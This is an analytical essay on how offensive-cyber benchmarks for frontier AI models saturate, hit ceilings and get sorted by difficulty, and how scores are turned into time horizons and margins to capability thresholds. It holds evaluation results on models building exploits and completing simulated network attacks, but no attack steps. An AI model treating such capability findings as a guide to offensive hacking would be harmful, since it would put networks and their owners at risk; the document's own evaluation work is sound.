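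Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview have the same score on Cybench but very different scores on ExploitGym, where a model has to turn known flaws into working exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 successes for Opus 4.6 and 157 for Mythos Preview, a gap whose size could not have been predicted from the models' Cybench scores.

### What a saturated test still shows

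When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it retired its internal capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, the two automated tests it had used to assess High cyber capability, because models had saturated them.

OpenAI used to report results on high-school, college and professional capture-the-flag challenges, and later kept only the professional ones. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 did so well on those that OpenAI didn't run the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro on them. For the GPT-5.6 models in July, OpenAI replaced the set with 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on them.

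Picking tasks that an older model failed makes a new test look harder than it is. Some tasks are included only because the model was unlucky, since a model with a 30% chance of solving a task will fail four attempts in a row about a quarter of the time. Others may be hard only for that particular model. The next model is likely to solve both kinds.

A test can also saturate because of how evaluators count attempts. GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight of OpenAI's 15 cyber ranges and GPT-5.5 passed 14, and the cyber tests in the GPT-5.6 system card no longer include the ranges. But a model needed only one success in 16 attempts to pass a range. A model with a 15% chance of success on each attempt at every range would be expected to pass about 93% of them. The same ranges might still have separated models well if scored by pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt.

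A saturated test is good evidence that a model has passed a low threshold, but it sets no upper limit on the model's ability. If the 35 Cybench challenges were a random sample, Mythos Preview's perfect score would put its success rate on similar challenges at 92% or more, with 95% confidence. OpenAI's retired tests were meant for the High threshold, and all three GPT-5.6 models exceeded the level on the capture-the-flag set that OpenAI associates with High. OpenAI therefore lost little evidence about High by retiring the tests. Sol's score of 96.7% could not have helped show that the model was below Critical, because a model well past Critical would have scored about the same.

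Small differences between near-perfect scores are not reliable evidence of which model is more capable. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Sol and GPT-5.5 each solved all 22 of its shorter challenges at least once. Astra solved 20 of the 22, though it is clearly the strongest of the three on harder tests.

Evaluators can still use an easy test to check their own set-up. If a strong model does badly on Cybench, the likely causes are refusals, broken tools or a small budget. Sol's first score was only 9.4%, mostly because of refusals. Cost can also distinguish models when their scores no longer do. Irregular estimated that Astra's cost per success across its suites was about a third of Sol's, assuming the same price per token.

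Saturation also spoils measures calculated from the scores. AISI estimates a model's time horizon by finding the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%. The longest task in its narrow suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Even with the 2.5-million-token cap, AISI found that Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. The models' success rates hardly drop across the suite, so a horizon slightly longer than the longest task fits the results about as well as a much longer one. AISI's error bars for these models therefore extend far upwards.

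### Ceilings below 100%

A test can be saturated at a score well below 100%. Epoch AI points out that faulty tasks, such as those with incorrect problem statements, can make the remaining points impossible to earn or a matter of luck.

CyberGym contains 1,507 known flaws in open-source software. The model reads a description of a flaw and has to write an input that crashes the flawed version of the program but not the version in which the developers say they fixed that flaw. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as the maximum score. It suspects that the true maximum is lower, because the instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts. Anthropic reports that the best models can crash the program in at least 95% of the tasks if any flaw counts.

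The top scores are close together. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives 81.8% for GPT-5.5, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for authorised security work. The scores could be this close because the test has a ceiling in the high 80s, or because the three models have similar ability.

Estimates of ability depend heavily on a test's ceiling, the share of its tasks that can be solved. Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. If every task is solvable, Mythos Preview's odds of success are 2.4 times those of Opus 4.6. If only 95% of tasks are solvable, its odds on those tasks are 2.9 times as high, and if only 86% are, they are 7.8 times as high.

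ExploitGym probably has a much lower ceiling. Its makers collected 898 real flaws without first checking that each one lets an attacker run arbitrary code, which is the model's task. They told Epoch AI that perhaps 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this in the default setting. A model that exploited every exploitable flaw would then score about 65%, and someone unaware of the ceiling would think it had failed a third of the test.

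Unachievable tasks hardly affect comparisons at low scores. Mythos Preview's 157 successes on ExploitGym are 17% of all the tasks, or about 27% of those that Epoch AI counts as achievable, and the adjustment raises other models' scores by the same proportion. Unachievable tasks matter more as scores rise. If a developer set an indicative threshold of 70% on ExploitGym, no model could reach it, however dangerous the model was.

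Graders can also create ceilings. In SEC-bench Pro, models look for flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, and the grader has to determine whether a crash came from the intended flaw. When preparing its report on Astra, OpenAI found that the public grader couldn't trace crashes to their causes accurately enough, which produced what it called an "error ceiling". OpenAI added a second AI agent that reviews the model's work and checks whether repairing the intended source files stops the crash, and told the test's maintainer about the improvement. Scores from before this change, including the 63.1% that Machine Heart gives for GPT-5.5, aren't safe to compare with later ones.

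The grading errors behind Opus 4.6's original 93% on Cybench had a similar effect.

The best protection against broken tasks is to prove that each task is solvable. Zhang and colleagues attached a working solution to every Cybench challenge and set up automatic checks that the solutions still worked. This is harder for tests built from real software flaws, because perhaps nobody has ever written an exploit for some of them. Experts could at least start by checking the tasks that every strong model fails on every attempt, since those are most likely to be broken.

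### Why GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked equal

In spring 2026, some people argued that Anthropic had exaggerated the hacking ability of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered the model too dangerous for general release and given it only to selected partners. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of tests, and no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch.

Part of the explanation is that Mythos Preview had two versions. The earlier one was a checkpoint, a version saved partway through development, and the later one is what Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. Some of the first published results came from the checkpoint, including the outside tests that Anthropic described in its system card.

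AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reports that the earlier checkpoint solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges and completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of the expert challenges (±15.9 points) and, according to its system card, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Two equally able models would differ by at least that much on The Last Ones more than half the time. AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on its self-contained tasks, but the lead was within the margin of error. Calling the two models equal was therefore a fair description of the available results.

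AISI then tested the newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better on both ranges.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1, 2 or 3 of 10, depending on the report | 0 of 10 |

GPT-5.5's own system card gives its count as one, the GPT-5.6 system card gives two, and AISI's later post gives three. AISI may have repeated the test or received more than one version of GPT-5.5.

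Even the newer results are weak evidence on their own. With ten attempts each, equally able models would produce a gap as wide as six successes against three about 37% of the time. The gap of three against none on Cooling Tower could also be luck.

The other part of the explanation is that, according to Epoch AI, many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the newer Mythos Preview were nearly saturated. On CyberGym, for instance, the two models scored about one point apart, near what may be the test's ceiling. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic write that no public test of exploit development was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when the company released it.

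Two harder tests appeared within weeks. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21. This count combines ordinary runs with runs in which the software prompted the model to keep going or to finish in time. No other model achieved this on any flaw with the same agent software, though one did on two flaws with its developer's own software. Equally capable models would produce such a split less than once in 10,000 times, even if Mythos Preview failed to exploit those two flaws. The gap may differ for flaws in other software.

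The ExploitGym results are harder to compare. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did better than every other model tested, with a limit of two hours per task. Its 157 successes give it a score of 17%, but Machine Heart reports a much higher score of 25.95% for GPT-5.5. This is probably because the set-ups differ. OpenAI runs 869 of the 898 tasks, and its GPT-5.6 system card reports results with both two-hour and six-hour limits.

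When Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview scored clearly higher than GPT-5.5, by several months of typical progress. The early comparisons had correctly described the earlier checkpoint on the tests available, but not the newer one that Anthropic's partners were using. A developer who judges a model's margin from one checkpoint has to test again if training continues, even if the model's name stays the same.

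It remains unclear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated test of finding vulnerabilities in source code, so it looked at the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations had disclosed. That number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

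By contrast, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used and heavily checked code library, and reported four problems that weren't real. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. But a program that other AI tools have already searched thoroughly may have few flaws left. If so, it is close to a saturated test, because an excellent tool and a merely good one would both find almost nothing.

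AISI expects its own ranges to saturate in the same way. They have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI is therefore building ranges with security monitoring and a live response to attacks, where it expects the strongest models to differ more.

### Tests on which models score zero

Several models initially scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of long attacks, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. The scores below are average success rates per attempt, from Epoch AI and OpenAI's system cards, for models before Astra. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that results from different developers are comparable.

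| Model | Average success |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |
| Muse Spark | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |

OpenAI's scores rose from 9% with GPT-5.4 to 26% with the next model, GPT-5.5. Nobody could have told from the two zeros how many models away such a jump was.

A score of zero puts an upper limit on a model's likely success rate. Irregular ran 11 scenarios for GPT-5.5. If a model failed all 11 with one attempt at each, its success rate would be below about 24% with 95% confidence. But a model with a one in 1,000 chance of success on each scenario would almost certainly score zero, and so would a model with a one in 100,000 chance. To reach a success rate of 25%, the first model's odds would have to triple a little over five times, and the second's between nine and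 ten times. If both models' odds tripled at the same steady rate, the second would take almost twice as long.

Scores on long tasks are especially likely to stay at zero and then rise quickly. Suppose an attack has 30 steps, and the model has to get every one right on the first try. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the attack about once in 800 attempts. At 90% per step it completes 4% of attempts, at 95% it completes 21%, and at 98% it completes 55%. The largest per-step improvement is from 80% to 90%, but it would barely change the score on a test that counts only complete attacks.

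Partial credit makes this kind of progress visible. Before Mythos Preview, no model had completed The Last Ones, but Opus 4.6 got through an average of 16 of its 32 steps. The earlier Mythos checkpoint averaged 22 and completed the attack three times. On Doing Life, a newer AISI range with more security measures, neither GPT-5.5 nor Sol reached the end, but GPT-5.5 got to step 21 of 23 in one of ten attempts and Sol did so in three.

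The number of steps a model completes is only a rough guide to how much ability it lacks, because the last few steps may be the hardest or need a different skill. A model can also fail for a reason unrelated to the skill being tested. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but the earlier Mythos checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes first. AISI noted that this failure didn't necessarily mean the checkpoint was bad at attacking industrial systems.

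Zhang and colleagues took another approach for Cybench, breaking each challenge into questions, such as which file contains the login details, and asking them in order. On one challenge, GPT-4o failed to name the file with the main flaw but answered the other four questions correctly, including the last, which asked for the flag. The questions show which parts a model can do, but they also point it to the right places, so the score is likely to overstate what the model could do alone.

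Partial results matter most for the hardest tests, because a developer's case for being below a threshold may depend on a score of zero. OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 below Critical partly because the model produced no working exploit of critical severity in any of the hardened programs it attacked. In the same tests, though, GPT-5.5 kept up research for days and found promising memory flaws, some of which it could partly control. OpenAI said the main obstacle was judging which leads to pursue and how to develop them. That finding is more useful than the zero for describing the margin, although it doesn't show how long the obstacle would last.

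## Challenge sets sorted by difficulty

An easy test and a hard one are more useful together, because a model that passes the first and fails the second has an ability somewhere between them. Many evaluators therefore sort the challenges in a single suite into difficulty tiers, which are groups labelled as similarly hard, and report a score for each tier.

### How evaluators decide what is hard

The simplest way to label a challenge's difficulty is by its intended audience, as OpenAI did with its old high-school, college and professional sets. These labels are coarse, since the hardest challenge in a high-school contest may well be harder than the easiest one in a professional contest.

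Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) used 50 unpublished challenges from the testing company Pattern Labs. The challenges fall into four difficulty tiers, which experts calibrated against public tasks. Strawman challenges only check that a model can follow instructions. Easy ones involve a common flaw in a new setting, Medium ones take several steps, and Hard ones require several insights and are difficult even for experienced practitioners.

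AISI defines its tiers by the kind of person who could typically solve the tasks. Its suite had 95 tasks in spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The security companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular helped build the advanced tasks, which include reverse engineering, attacks on cryptography and exploits for memory flaws. The definitions below come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The counts come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which used a 70-task subset to compare new models with old ones.

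| Tier | Who could typically solve the tasks | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical person with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with 1 to 3 years of professional security experience | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3 to 10 years, or a specialist such as a ransomware developer | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with at least 10 years and deep knowledge of several areas | 8 |

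These labels are easy to connect to a threat scenario, such as a non-expert who becomes as effective as an apprentice with a model's help. But years of experience are a rough measure of skill. The glossary of the *Trends Report* gives an apprentice 1 to 3 years of experience, while its summary gives less than one year. A specialist in browser exploits might solve an Expert browser task but fail an Apprentice cryptography task.

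Evaluators can avoid such judgements by timing people. This is expensive because skilled people have to attempt every task, including ones that take a whole day. Cybench avoids this expense by using competition records of how long the first team took to solve each challenge.

A first-solve time is the human equivalent of pass@k, because it is the best result from many attempts. If each team has a 10% chance of solving a challenge within an hour, the chance that at least one team does so is 65% with ten teams and nearly 100% with a hundred. The same challenge would therefore look harder at a small competition than at a large one. First-solve times also describe the strongest teams, whereas a timing study can recruit the kind of people the threat scenario involves.

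### The effect of the task mix

Suppose Model A solves 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and Model B solves 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. Which model has the higher average depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks. Model B might be better at hacking but refuse more often, which could explain its lower score on easy tasks.

| Suite of 40 tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 easy, 10 hard | 72.5% | 70% |
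| 20 easy, 20 hard | 55% | 60% |
| 10 easy, 30 hard | 37.5% | 50% |

Model A has the higher average score whenever more than two-thirds of the tasks are easy. Model B is more worrying for a capability threshold that describes attacks on hardened systems, but an evaluator who saw only the models' averages on the easiest suite would think Model A was.

The same thing happens with real results. In the tests by Rodriguez and colleagues, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved both Strawman challenges, 4 of 8 Easy, 4 of 28 Medium and 1 of 12 Hard. Its overall score was 11 of 50, or 22%, but the average would be 43% if each tier counted equally.

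A profile, meaning a separate score for each tier, avoids this problem. Readers can use it to calculate the average for a different mix of tasks, which they can't do from an average alone. A profile also shows where progress is happening. In tests by Irregular, the best available models scored near zero on the hard tier until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. The set-ups changed too, so some of that rise may have come from better agent software.

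Comparing averages is safer when models score similarly in each difficulty tier. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in all four tiers of the 70-task subset, so a different mix of the same tiers would have led to much the same conclusion. That conclusion might not hold for longer attacks, since GLM-5.2 got only about as far as the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones.

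Each score in a profile is less precise than an overall score because it comes from fewer tasks. Splitting a suite of 40 tasks into four tiers of ten doubles the standard error of each score, to 15.8 points at a score of 50%. If a model solved four of the eight Expert tasks in AISI's subset, its score would have a 95% Wilson interval of 22% to 78%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the interval is 6% to 31% on Medium challenges and 1% to 35% on Hard ones, so these results don't establish that its success rate is lower on Hard challenges.

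More scores also mean more chances of a false alarm. If evaluators compare two equally able models separately in four tiers, using the usual 5% significance level, they will find a significant difference in at least one tier nearly one time in five.

### AISI's Expert-tier results

The lower tiers of AISI's suite no longer separate the strongest models, which leaves the Expert tier for comparing them. The Decoder reports that leading models have solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026, and that GPT-5.5 scored 99% on Practitioner tasks. The ± values are AISI's, and the last column assumes that each is one standard error.

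| Model | Average success on Expert tasks | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% ± 8.0 | 56% to 87% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% ± 8.7 | 52% to 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% ± 9.8 | 33% to 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% ± 10.0 | 29% to 68% |

The Expert tier probably had 21 tasks. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview, it ran five attempts at each task in the upper two tiers. If it did the same here, 21 tasks would give 105 attempts, and the four scores would correspond to 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes. The 70-task subset contains 62 tasks below Expert level, so the suite of 95 can include at most 33 Expert tasks. With five attempts per task, no other number up to 33 produces all four percentages.

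According to its *Trends Report*, AISI shows one standard error by default, calculated as the standard deviation of the model's per-task success rates divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The ±8.0 here appears to be one standard error. Another published result for GPT-5.5 on the Expert tasks is 66.7% ± 15.9, and 15.9 is almost exactly twice 8.0, as expected if the larger figure is a 95% interval. Also, if ±8.0 were itself a 95% interval, the standard error would be 4.1 points, which is less than the 4.4 points expected from luck alone in 105 attempts, even if all the tasks were equally hard.

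If the ± values were 95% intervals, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both be clearly ahead of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7. If they are standard errors, whether those two models are clearly ahead depends on how closely the models' results agree from task to task. A paired comparison would be more precise, but it would need results for each task. The table shows the intervals for no correlation and for an assumed correlation of 0.5.

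| Comparison | Gap in points | 95% interval, no correlation | 95% interval, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 over Mythos Preview | 2.9 | −20 to 26 | −14 to 19 |
| GPT-5.5 over GPT-5.4 | 19.0 | −6 to 44 | 1 to 37 |
| GPT-5.5 over Opus 4.7 | 22.9 | −2 to 48 | 5 to 41 |
| Mythos Preview over GPT-5.4 | 16.2 | −9 to 42 | −2 to 34 |
| Mythos Preview over Opus 4.7 | 20.0 | −6 to 46 | 2 to 38 |

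GPT-5.5 is therefore probably better than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 on tasks like these, and Mythos Preview is probably better than Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.4 is less certain. There is no good evidence about whether GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview is better. The 73% that AISI first reported for Mythos Preview would put it ahead of GPT-5.5.

An overall average would have made the large gaps look trivial. If GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both solved every task below Expert level, their 22.9-point gap on Expert tasks would shrink to about 5 points across all 95 tasks. On the 70-task subset, which has only eight Expert tasks, the same Expert gap would shrink to 2.6 points.

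### From tiers to a time horizon

All tasks within a tier count as equally hard, although one Practitioner task might take an expert half an hour and another a day. If evaluators know how long each task takes a person, they can use those times directly to estimate a time horizon.

METR developed this method for software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write its basic formula as

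log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where t is the time a task takes a person and p is the model's chance of solving it. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable model, and β describes how quickly the odds fall each time the task length doubles. Evaluators choose the α and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, which is an ordinary logistic regression. They then solve for the length at which p equals the chosen success rate q:

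t = 2^((α − log(q / (1 − q))) / β)

At 50% success, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

For example, suppose the fit gives β = 0.693 and α = 4.09, with time in minutes. Because 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, the model's odds of success halve each time the task length doubles.

| Task length for a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
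| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Another model whose odds of success fell to a quarter with each doubling of task length could have the same 50% horizon but an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. The horizon at one success rate therefore doesn't determine the horizon at another.

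For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. The method does not account for how long the model takes.

### Where the human times come from

METR usually has about four people attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of tasks, this was impossible or gave an invalid result, for instance because too few people succeeded, so METR used an expert's value. Counting only successes makes very hard tasks look shorter than they are. If one expert solves a task in three hours and three others give up after eight, the recorded time is three hours.

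AISI timed experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. If those estimates were all 50% too high on long tasks, a reported horizon of 12 hours would really be 8 hours. Random errors would also distort the results, because they weaken the measured relationship between time and success. This flattens the fitted curve and tends to push the 80% horizon further below the 50% one.

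Early estimates of time horizons for hacking varied widely. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks that took experts from half a second to 25 hours. It found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes. AISI's *Trends Report* put the figure at over an hour for about the same time. The two studies used different tasks, agent software and human times, and it isn't clear which difference mattered most. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists single-shot evaluations among the earlier Peters study's shortcomings.

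Peters's company, Lyptus Research, later ran a larger study of 291 tasks with help from ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the study's 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex as about three hours with two million tokens. A larger token budget raised the horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Because a horizon depends on the model, the suite and the token budget, a developer can't compare a threshold in hours from one suite with a horizon from another.

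### AISI's six longest tasks

AISI has few human timings for the six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Long-horizon estimates depend heavily on these tasks, so the results could have been noticeably different if AISI had chosen six that were easier or harder for models.

Mythos Preview got perfect results on these six tasks, and GPT-5.5 matched them once AISI removed the token cap, but six tasks are too few to prove an 80% horizon beyond eight hours. Even if the tasks were drawn at random, six successes out of six would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of 61% on such tasks. Results on shorter tasks make a rate that low less likely, but only if the same curve applies at every length.

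The upper end is even less certain. Suppose each of the six tasks takes ten hours, the model's odds of success halve with every doubling of task length, and its results on different tasks are independent. The chance of solving all six would be 26% if its 80% horizon were 10 hours, 49% if it were 20 hours and 86% if it were 100 hours. A horizon ten times as long therefore makes a perfect result only about three times as likely.

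AISI calculates its error bars by resampling tasks and attempts 1,000 times. This accounts for chance in which tasks the suite contains and how the attempts turned out, but not for errors in the human times or a curve with the wrong shape.

### Whether models find the same tasks hard

A time horizon is based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are also harder for models. AISI notes that this is only roughly true, because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. The Lyptus study improves the human times, but calculating a horizon can't test the assumption, because the assumption is already built into the formula.

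Item response models offer a test. Psychologists developed them for exams, to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, apply a version to AI that adds one term, a, to the logistic curve for a model of ability θ and a task of difficulty b:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The new term, a, is the task's discrimination, or how sharply the task separates weaker models from stronger ones. If a is 0, as it might be for a task with a broken grader, every model has the same chance of solving the task. The method estimates a, the task's difficulty b and each model's ability from which models solved which tasks. It doesn't use human completion times to estimate b, so researchers can compare the two afterwards.

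On METR's 170 software tasks, Liu and colleagues found that a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variance. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. On Cybench, predictions from that line explained only 45% of the variance in first-solve times.

The lower figure doesn't prove that human time is a worse guide to difficulty in hacking. First-solve times are noisy because they depend on who entered the competition. Liu and colleagues also had to leave out every challenge that no model solved, because the data don't show how hard those are. The remaining challenges probably covered a fairly narrow range of times, which would explain how 92% of the predictions could be within a factor of two of the real time despite the modest correlation. Their result is still the most direct evidence available for hacking tasks,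 but it is much weaker than the evidence for software.

Even for software, the relationship between human time and difficulty is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, fitting a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

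The bend also changed the estimated horizons of individual models. For several models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates differed substantially from METR's, and some fell outside METR's 95% intervals, which assumed a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did by all 12 of their measures.

They also found signs that the time a task takes people leaves out much of what makes it hard for a model. A model's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if human time captured everything relevant and the attempts were independent. Evidently, a model can find one task trivial and another impossible even when both take people equally long.

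It is still unknown whether hacking tasks have a similar flat stretch, or where it would be. If they do, a developer could see a model's horizon jump from 4 to 16 minutes after a very small improvement. On a steep stretch, a large improvement might barely move the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian point out that nothing guarantees a straight line for tasks longer than those already tested, and these longer tasks matter most for a high threshold.

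Difficulty also varies by skill. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 40% of the operational-security challenges in Google DeepMind's set, which include avoiding detection, but only 6% of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra was weakest at evasion on Irregular's shorter challenges. The comparison is loose because the challenges were different, but it suggests that one ability and one difficulty scale are not enough, since the same skills would then be hardest for every model.

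In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, novices and technical people found a set of harder challenges very difficult, even with eight hours and chatbots from August 2025. People without security expertise can now solve all of them with AI agents. This shows that the time an unaided person needs is a poor guide to what an attacker with a model can do. But a dramatic improvement in models is not, by itself, evidence that the order of difficulty has changed, since a much better model would solve the hard challenges whatever the order.

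A developer could ignore how long tasks take humans and place models on the item response scale instead. Nguyen and Fithian found that these ability estimates, after rescaling, almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, so METR's figures may be a good measure of general software ability even where they are wrong about task length. But the scale has no natural units, so nothing on it corresponds to the terms that capability thresholds use, such as an apprentice, a hardened system or a day of expert work. It also can't place a task that no model has solved, so evaluators still need a human judgement of that task's difficulty to say how far a model is from solving it.

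## From a score to a margin with an interval

A developer can know a model's score to within a few points and still not know how far the model is from a capability threshold. The margin is the difference between two positions on the same scale:

margin = position of the threshold − position of the model

Test scores estimate only the model's position. The threshold is described in a paragraph of text, so someone has to judge which score, task length or date it corresponds to.

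That judgement has an error of its own. If the errors in the two positions are independent, and their 95% intervals have half-widths h_T for the threshold and h_M for the model, the half-width for the margin is

√(h_T² + h_M²)

The uncertainty in the margin comes mostly from the larger of the two errors. If evaluators know a model's position to within 5 points and the threshold's to within 20, the margin is uncertain by 20.6 points. Testing the model until the error in its position disappeared would only reduce that to 20.

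Errors that affect the model's position and the threshold equally cancel out. If evaluators overestimated every human completion time in a suite by 50%, a model's time horizon and a threshold based on the same times would both be 50% too long, but the ratio between them would still be right. Poor elicitation doesn't cancel, because weak prompts lower the model's position but not the threshold.

### Points, hours and months

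The simplest unit is score points. The invented model that solved 10 of 40 challenges was 15 points below the apprentices' 40%. Its standard error is about 7 points. If the apprentices' average has a standard error of 5 points, the 95% interval for the margin runs from about −2 to 32 points, so the model might be slightly better than the apprentices. (This interval is somewhat too wide if both attempted the same challenges, since part of the error is then shared.)

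A margin in points is hard to interpret because equal gaps in points can reflect very different gaps in ability. It also applies to only one suite, so it becomes useless when the developer retires that suite.

Task length travels a little better. If a threshold corresponds to tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and a model's horizon is 10 hours, the model is 30 hours short. The ratio is more useful than the difference, because horizons have grown by repeated doubling:

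margin in doublings = log₂(threshold length / model's horizon)

If the model's horizon is 10 hours and the threshold is 40 hours, the margin is log₂(40/10), or 2 doublings. Suppose each figure is uncertain by a factor of two at 95% confidence, so the horizon is between 5 and 20 hours and the threshold is between 20 and 80. A factor of two is one doubling, so the margin is uncertain by √(1² + 1²), or 1.4 doublings. It therefore lies between about 0.6 and 3.4 doublings, so the threshold tasks are between 1.5 and 11 times as long as the model's horizon. Adding the two uncertainties directly would give a range of 0 to 4 doublings, but both figures are unlikely to be that wrong at once.

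The horizon also has to be measured with a realistic token budget. When AISI used a larger budget, the horizon rose from 2 hours to 14, or 2.8 doublings, which is more than the margin in the example. If a developer measured the 10 hours with a small budget, the model could already be past the threshold, even though the interval from 0.6 to 3.4 seems to exclude this.

Multiplying the margin in doublings by the time each doubling takes converts it to months. At 4.7 months per doubling, a margin of 2 doublings is 9.4 months, with a range of about 3 to 16. The leading models would need that long to cover the gap if progress continued at that rate. The tested model itself gets closer to the threshold only if people find better ways to use it.

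Months are the unit a company or a government can plan around. Stating the margin in months also requires the most assumptions, because it adds a forecast to the uncertain positions of the model and the threshold.

### The speed of the trend

Researchers estimate a doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the doubling time for hacking tasks was 8 months, and by February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months. Horizons would grow almost threefold in a year at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one.

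Here is the invented margin of 2 doublings at several speeds. The ranges include only the uncertainty in the two positions.

| Months per doubling | Margin | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 8.2 months | 2.4 to 14 |
| 4.7 | 9.4 months | 2.8 to 16 |
| 5.0 | 10 months | 2.9 to 17 |
| 8.0 | 16 months | 4.7 to 27 |

AISI recalculated the figure leaving out one model at a time from a short list, and 4.1 and 5.0 are the lowest and highest results. They show that no single model was responsible for the trend, but they are not a confidence interval. They don't show what a different year of progress would have looked like, or account for any error in the human completion times.

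Even a fairly large error in the doubling time adds little uncertainty to the margin here. If the true doubling time could be 1.5 months higher or lower than 4.7 months, the range for the margin widens from about 3–16 months to about 2–17 months. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about where the model and the threshold sit.

A change in the trend is more serious. The revision to the doubling time between November and February would alone have cut this margin from 16 months to 9.4. Three months had also passed by February, so a developer relying on the first estimate would have expected 13 months to remain. Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it says its data don't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

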